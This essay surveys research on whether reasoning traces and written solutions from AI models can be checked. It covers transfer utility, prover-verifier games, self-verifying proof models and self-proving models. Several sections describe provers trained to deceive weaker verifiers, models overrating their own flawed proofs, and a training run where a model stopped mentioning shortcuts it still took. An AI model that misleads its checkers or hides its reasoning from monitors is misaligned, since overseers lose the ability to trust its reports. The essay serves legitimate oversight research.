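*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported a more extreme problem, that R1 often wrote gibberish. The cause now looks like a fault in how one hosting company ran the model. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code on the same 100 science questions using a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of traces scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. R1 also answered slightly more questions correctly. Jose replied that the criticism was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

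### Giving a weaker model part of the trace

Another way to test a trace is to see whether a weaker model can use it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, call this *transfer utility*. They show the weaker model the first few sentences of a trace and have it continue to an answer. They repeat this, adding three sentences each time, until they have shown it the whole trace.

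They summarise the results with two measures. The first is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points. The second, which measures evenness, depends on where the weaker model first gets each problem right. If h(x) is the share of problems it first solves at cut-off x, and there are N cut-offs, then

evenness = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log N.

Problems that the weaker model never solves don't count towards evenness. The following example uses invented figures for three authors and four cut-offs, and assumes that once the weaker model solves a problem, it also solves it at every later cut-off.

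| Author | 25% of trace | 50% | 75% | 100% | Average accuracy | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% | 35% | 46% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Author C puts the answer in the first sentence, which gives a perfect average without explaining anything. The evenness score is meant to detect this, but it describes a collection of traces rather than any single one. Author A would also score 100% if every trace revealed the whole solution in one sentence, provided that sentence's position varied between traces.

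### Accurate models and concise models

Roytburg and colleagues had 12 open models attempt 7,033 problems in mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and law-school logic (LSAT), which produced 84,396 traces. About 63,500 of these reached the correct answer, and the main results use only correct traces. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which solved only 20–27% of the problems on their own.

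The researchers also measured each trace's length, redundancy and backtracking. Redundancy is the share of sentences that closely resemble an earlier one, and backtracking is the number of times the model abandons or revises an approach, as judged by another model. The table gives the ranks of six of the 12 models, where 1 means the shortest, least repetitive or most useful traces.

| Model (accuracy on the problems) | Length | Redundancy | Backtracking | Weaker model's average accuracy | Evenness |
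|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (81%) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (70%) | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70%) | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small (62%) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B (58%) | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B (49%) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

No model ranks in the top three on all five measures. The five models with the shortest traces all rank seventh or lower on the weaker model's average accuracy. One likely reason is that strong models skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

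Longer traces helped the weaker models more, with a correlation of 0.68 between length and average accuracy. But this measure doesn't include reading time. On MATH, Kimi's traces were nearly four times as long as GPT-OSS-120B's, so a reader might check the shorter ones faster, even after filling in some gaps. Kimi also ranked first partly because some of its excerpts already contained the answer. When Roytburg and colleagues left out all such excerpts, Kimi fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA.

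They also report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's own accuracy and how much its traces help the weaker models, and conclude that current training makes traces harder for weaker readers to use. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation combines results from all three tests. Calculated for each test from the published figures, it is about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With 12 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero. The combined correlation is stronger mainly because the models did best on MATH, where their traces helped least, and worst on GPQA, where their traces helped most.

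### Whether useful traces make errors easier to catch

Finishing someone else's solution is a different task from finding a mistake in it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore gave Phi-3-Mini whole traces from 11 of the models and asked it whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong traces came from problems that most of the models had failed. Others were originally correct, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted an error and carried it through to a wrong answer.

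The table shows how closely each author's transfer utility, measured by average accuracy, matched Phi-3-Mini's error-detection score. That score combines the share of wrong traces it detected with the share of its flags that were correct.

| Test | Errors | Correlation | Correlation after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Planted | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| MATH | Natural | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| LSAT | Planted | 0.66 | 0.48 |
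| LSAT | Natural | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | Planted | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| GPQA | Natural | −0.71 | −0.44 |

After adjustment for length, only the figure for planted errors on MATH is statistically significant. On GPQA, Phi-3-Mini did barely better than guessing, probably because it lacked the scientific knowledge to identify false statements. A clear trace can't supply that knowledge, since a false statement can be as clear as a true one.

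On MATH, detection rates differed widely depending on which model wrote the trace. Phi-3-Mini caught 88% of the errors planted in Kimi's traces and 77% of those in GPT-OSS-120B's. With natural errors, it caught 73% of Kimi's wrong traces and only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The comparison on natural errors is less fair because the models didn't all fail the same problems. But it is worrying that this weak checker missed the most accurate model's errors most often.

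The result also depends on the checker. OLMo-3-7B showed a similar pattern to Phi-3-Mini for planted errors on MATH, but the correlation for Llama-3.2-1B was −0.61. Llama's verdicts were worse than guessing, so that correlation may mean little.

### Correct answers from invalid traces

These tests don't show how often a trace that reaches the right answer is a valid argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures this using artificial word problems for which a program can identify exactly which quantities each step should use. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

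One problem asks how many organs there are in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 of one organ. The marsh has three more manatees than that, or 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. A correct trace adds the 21 glands to the 18 other organs to get 39, or 16 modulo 23, then multiplies by the 21 manatees to get 336, or 14 modulo 23. If a trace added the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, every later value and the final answer would still be correct, because both numbers are 21, even though adding manatees to organs makes no sense.

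The researchers trained a small model, about the size of GPT-2, only on correct traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including some longer than any in its training data.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

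At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. Of these, 366 had a fault that was visible in the trace itself, usually text that the checking program couldn't parse. The other 384 had faults that showed up only when the program compared the trace with the problem. A checker who saw only the trace would have passed them. Similarly, a checker who sees one addition at a time can't tell whether someone copied the numbers correctly.

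The 31.6% figure probably overstates how often this would happen with ordinary arithmetic. In most of the 384 cases, either the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, or a later multiplication by zero removed the error. These coincidences are much more common when there are only 23 possible values and about 15% of the answers are zero. The model was also tiny by current standards. A better-supported conclusion is that a trace's reliability on familiar problems may not carry over to harder ones.

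In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in every training trace. The model learned to begin its own traces with similar gibberish, so none of them was valid. It still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, while a model trained to answer without a trace solved 25%. The model could evidently use traces that no reader would accept as arguments.

They also trained a model on traces from different problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, which they present as evidence that a trace can be "pure ritual". But the model trained without traces correctly answered 88%, so the unrelated traces didn't help.

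A trace can still help when a write-up omits a calculation, because the trace may contain it. False starts might also show which parts were hard, as rough patches in a human-written proof sometimes do. But the missing step may not be in the trace either. Although Qwen3-235B scored 95% for coverage, Emmons and colleagues' rater found cases where it seemed to guess a crucial step and hide the guess, and others where it presented an intermediate result as remembered from a textbook. A checker who finds such a gap still has to prove the step or look it up.

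## Training models to write arguments that are easy to check

Developers who reward a model only for correct answers can end up with solutions that readers can't follow. They can also reward ease of checking by having a second, weaker model judge the solutions. But training may then teach the first model to mislead the weaker one, if that is easier than convincing it with a sound argument.

### The prover-verifier game

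Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned the idea of interactive proofs into a training method. In a *prover-verifier game*, two neural networks learn together. The weaker one, the verifier, gets a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The stronger one, the prover, gets a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. Their rewards align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

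In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 picture contained a blue plus sign, but could see only part of it. The prover saw the whole picture and learned to send the coordinates of a blue plus if there was one, or of the most similar patch if there wasn't. The verifier looked there and answered "yes" if it found a blue plus and "no" if it didn't.

Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and went on training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim. Another verifier, which had learned alongside a prover that only ever helped, rejected none. (Their tables call this measure precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have zero precision. Their text also calls it specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits the figures.)

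The outcome depends on which network chooses its strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can learn to recognise its habits, so the prover's safest strategy is to send messages with no information. If the verifier chooses first, its rule must work against every prover, because the prover will exploit any weakness. Anil and colleagues prove that letting the verifier choose first leads to a complete and sound rule if one exists, provided that the verifier chooses its rule before seeing the question. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) study versions of the game in which the verifier can interact with the prover.

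### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the method to written solutions of grade-school word problems, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The prover writes a solution, and a much smaller verifier scores how convincing it is. Their definition of checkability has two parts:

- *Completeness*: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
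- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same family of models.

A solution counts as "correct" here if its final answer is right, even if one of its steps is invalid. No neural network will meet these conditions for every problem, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how often the helpful prover was right and how much training another model needed to fool the verifier.

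A single model plays both a *helpful* and a *sneaky* prover, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it gets rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it gets them for incorrect solutions that do. Each round of training has three stages:

1. The researchers train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
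2. They train a new prover, in both roles, to get high scores from that verifier.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

A trick that works in one round is therefore part of the verifier's training data in the next. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples for a question in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover got 36 by writing 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. A program that tests equations would catch the first error but not the second, because both multiplications in the second solution are correct.

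### How the reward works

The most effective reward compares each solution with the rest of a batch that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch's average score. If V′ is zero or negative, the solution gets a reward of −1. If V′ is positive, the solution gets V′ when its correctness suits the role and −V′ when it doesn't.

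The table uses invented scores with an average of 1, and shows what the same four solutions would earn in each role.

| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the model has to write solutions that are both correct and convincing to the verifier, because an unconvincing correct solution earns no more than an unconvincing wrong one.

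Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty to any solution whose correctness didn't match its role and otherwise used the verifier's score. This worked less well, probably because the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let a verifier tell right from wrong without checking the mathematics. With the more effective reward, a small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last.

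### What people could judge in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with at most 45 seconds for each solution. Kirchner and colleagues gave each contractor a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each model, so guessing would score about 50%.

A model trained only for correct answers became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often answered the same question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

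Over successive rounds of checkability training, people judged solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover was substantially more accurate than the starting model, but it had gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

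The time limit may explain part of the difference in people's judgements, since 45 seconds may be too short to finish a long solution. The problems were also easy enough for most adults to solve, so the results may not apply to arguments that readers couldn't have produced. In each round, Kirchner and colleagues excluded about a third of the problems because a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong, which left out many of the easiest and hardest cases.

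More importantly, the main test didn't include the sneaky prover, so it measured how well people caught a model's ordinary mistakes, not errors written to deceive. The evidence on deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which people's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues mention this decline in their abstract but later warn that the pilot may have been flawed. Its ten judges had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so they could have improved with practice or grown tired. Practice would have made a real decline look smaller, and fatigue could have lowered accuracy even if the solutions hadn't become harder to judge.

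### How strong the verifier should be

Training went similarly with verifiers whose pretraining used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computation as the prover's. It became unstable with a verifier whose pretraining used 1/10,000 as much. One solution to the question about Shawna's father repeated stock phrases for several lines and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Another possibility is that a verifier able to solve the problems alone doesn't need a clear solution. But the researchers didn't tune the settings for each size, and the human judgements of these solutions came from the flawed pilot.

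Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate provers only to deceive the verifier. When the verifier had 1/100 of the prover's computation, no deceptive prover succeeded within 8,000 training steps in any round after the initial one. At 1/1,000, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. A developer therefore needs a verifier strong enough to resist deception but still weak enough to need a clear explanation.

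### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

Part of the legibility tax may come from using the same text both to find the answer and to explain it to people, as the model did in the 2024 experiment. Kirchner and colleagues thought that a second model might be able to turn the first model's working into a readable solution with little or no loss of accuracy.

Kim and Lee first trained a *solver* only for correct answers, then stopped changing it. Next they trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier would accept them, while keeping the solver's answer. They also trained a sneaky translator, which had the right answer, to argue for a different one. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

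| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. But a translator can keep the answer by copying it, so this figure doesn't show whether the new text is easier to check, which is what matters. Kim and Lee did no human tests. Their evidence is that the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the translations looked shorter and better organised.

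The gap of almost 35 points between the translator and the original game probably overstates the benefit. Kim and Lee's version of the original game differed from Kirchner and colleagues' in several ways, and its accuracy was far lower than the 60% reported in 2024. Its prover also could not reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee say may be another main cause of the tax. All the models were small and several years behind the best ones available in 2026.

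One of the printed translations suggests that shorter solutions aren't always easier to check. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After the last round, the translator wrote 42 for yesterday, 3 × 42 = 126 for today, and 168 for the total.

The honest translation leaves out the addition, 42 + 126, which the solver had included. The sneaky translator's version has the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. Kim and Lee praise the honest translation for getting straight to the point, but the missing addition is the one step that would show a reader which answer is right.

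The honest translator also has to rewrite the solver's wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are then trying to get a wrong answer accepted. Their reward is meant to discourage this by taking more points from a wrong answer the more convincing it is. But a translation that is less convincing than average loses a fixed 2 points, while with four translations per problem, their scaling of the scores limits a convincing one's loss to about 1.7. So the translator still does better by making a wrong answer convincing.

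### Whether a write-up must show how the model found the answer

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the original. They also tell the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't test this, so the translator can give a different argument.

This is harmless for a proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining how a model reasoned from giving readers a solution they can verify.

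The history behind an argument matters more when the argument offers evidence instead of proof. Suppose a model tests 20 useless drugs and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A write-up that described only the successful test could be correct in every line and still mislead, because the reader needs to know about the other 19. Someone deciding whether to follow a model's recommendation may also want to know whether the model left out any of its reasons.

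A write-up can therefore differ from the trace, but nobody should present it as a record of the trace. The write-up should also disclose any part of the search that affects how much weight the evidence deserves.

### Models that grade and repair their own proofs

Proofs usually have no final answer for a program to check, so training needs another source of reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade machine-written proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the grade.

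At first, the verifier could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right grade, even if it invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades.

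The model that writes the proofs had a similar weakness. When asked to write and assess a proof together, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an honest assessment of it. The table shows the result if the meta-verifier gives the written assessment full marks.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
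|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model is always rewarded more for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and most for fixing it. It can therefore revise a proof until it finds nothing left to correct. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs, ran 64 checks on each, and revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks or they reached 16 rounds.

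Experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

These results are good evidence that the model's checks track correctness on competition problems. They are weaker evidence that its proofs are easy to check, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a sneaky prover or report how long the experts took. The same model also wrote and checked the final proofs, so its 64 checks could all miss the same error. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' grades entirely, though Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement.

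### Answers with a proof that a fixed program can check

A learned verifier can also be fooled. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a handwritten checking program that has been proved sound. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then proves to the program that the answer is correct.

Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 30 and 21, the model answers 3 and supplies the numbers −2 and 3 as its proof. The program checks that 3 divides both 30 and 21, and that −2 × 30 + 3 × 21 = 3. Any number that divides both 30 and 21 also divides the left side of that equation, so it must divide 3 and cannot be larger than 3.

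Amit and colleagues trained a very small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples of proofs, then rewards from the checking program | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to give proofs reduced accuracy by only about one point. The model still fails to prove some of its answers, but no model can get the checking program to accept a wrong answer. But someone has to design a sound checking program for each task, and Amit and colleagues' methods also need a separate model for each task. Models that write Lean proofs work on the same principle, with Lean's kernel as the fixed checking program.

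### Whether the writer learns to persuade the checker

The main objection to all these methods is that a writer rewarded by a checker will learn to produce whatever the checker accepts, even if it is wrong. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts only 1% of incorrect solutions. A writer that tries 500 different incorrect solutions has about a 99% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the verdicts are independent. Training finds such solutions much more efficiently than random trials, so a low error rate on ordinary mistakes gives little protection.

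Kirchner and colleagues observed this when they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the misleading solutions generally delayed this collapse in later rounds, and with some verifiers it didn't happen within the full 8,000 steps. But people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions, though this result also comes from the flawed pilot. The same problem occurred with process reward models, when a model trained on step scores received high scores for wrong solutions.

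The objection therefore applies to rewards that depend only on a learned checker. It is weaker when the reward also depends on known answers, as in the helpful role, because a convincing wrong solution then loses points. It does not apply to a sound checking program that tests the right claim.

Neither defence is available for most of the arguments people want help with. An open research question has no known answer to train on, and a legal or scientific argument has no sound checking program. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write legibly on solved problems will also do so on other subjects, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this. Their method also produces a model trained to write convincing errors, which can do so again if its instructions are changed. They suggest using that model's output to train better critics.

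It is still unknown whether people can resist a writer trained in this way. A good test would show readers sneaky solutions from every round, in random order, to problems the readers couldn't solve themselves.

### Training the write-up and leaving the trace alone

Developers could also apply pressure to the reasoning trace, for instance by penalising a model that writes about taking a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which such pressure made the model discuss shortcuts less often, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose.

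This favours training only the write-up. A trace is useful for monitoring because it may reveal things the model would leave out of its final answer, but penalising the model for admitting to a behaviour there can remove the admission without changing the behaviour. Kirchner and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2024, that training pressure on the trace could reduce accuracy and encourage a model to hide its intentions. The write-up is meant to give readers an argument that holds up when checked. Separating the two texts also lets the solver reason in whatever way works best.

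Google's evidence is limited to one small run that was not part of any production model. If one model writes both texts, training on the write-up may also change the trace, because both depend on the same parameters. A separate translator avoids this but needs extra computation, and it may hide a gap that was obvious in the original.

Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't keep it readable either. The model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correct answers still came to write unintelligible solutions. A developer who wants to monitor traces may therefore have to accept less readable ones or look for a way to keep them readable without rewarding concealment.

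Some training on intermediate work may help. Amit and colleagues got their best results with self-proving models by training them on the intermediate steps of the calculation, which the model wrote out before its proof. The checking program never saw those steps. But this training gave the model correct working to imitate and didn't penalise it for revealing anything, so it created no incentive for the model to hide what it was doing.
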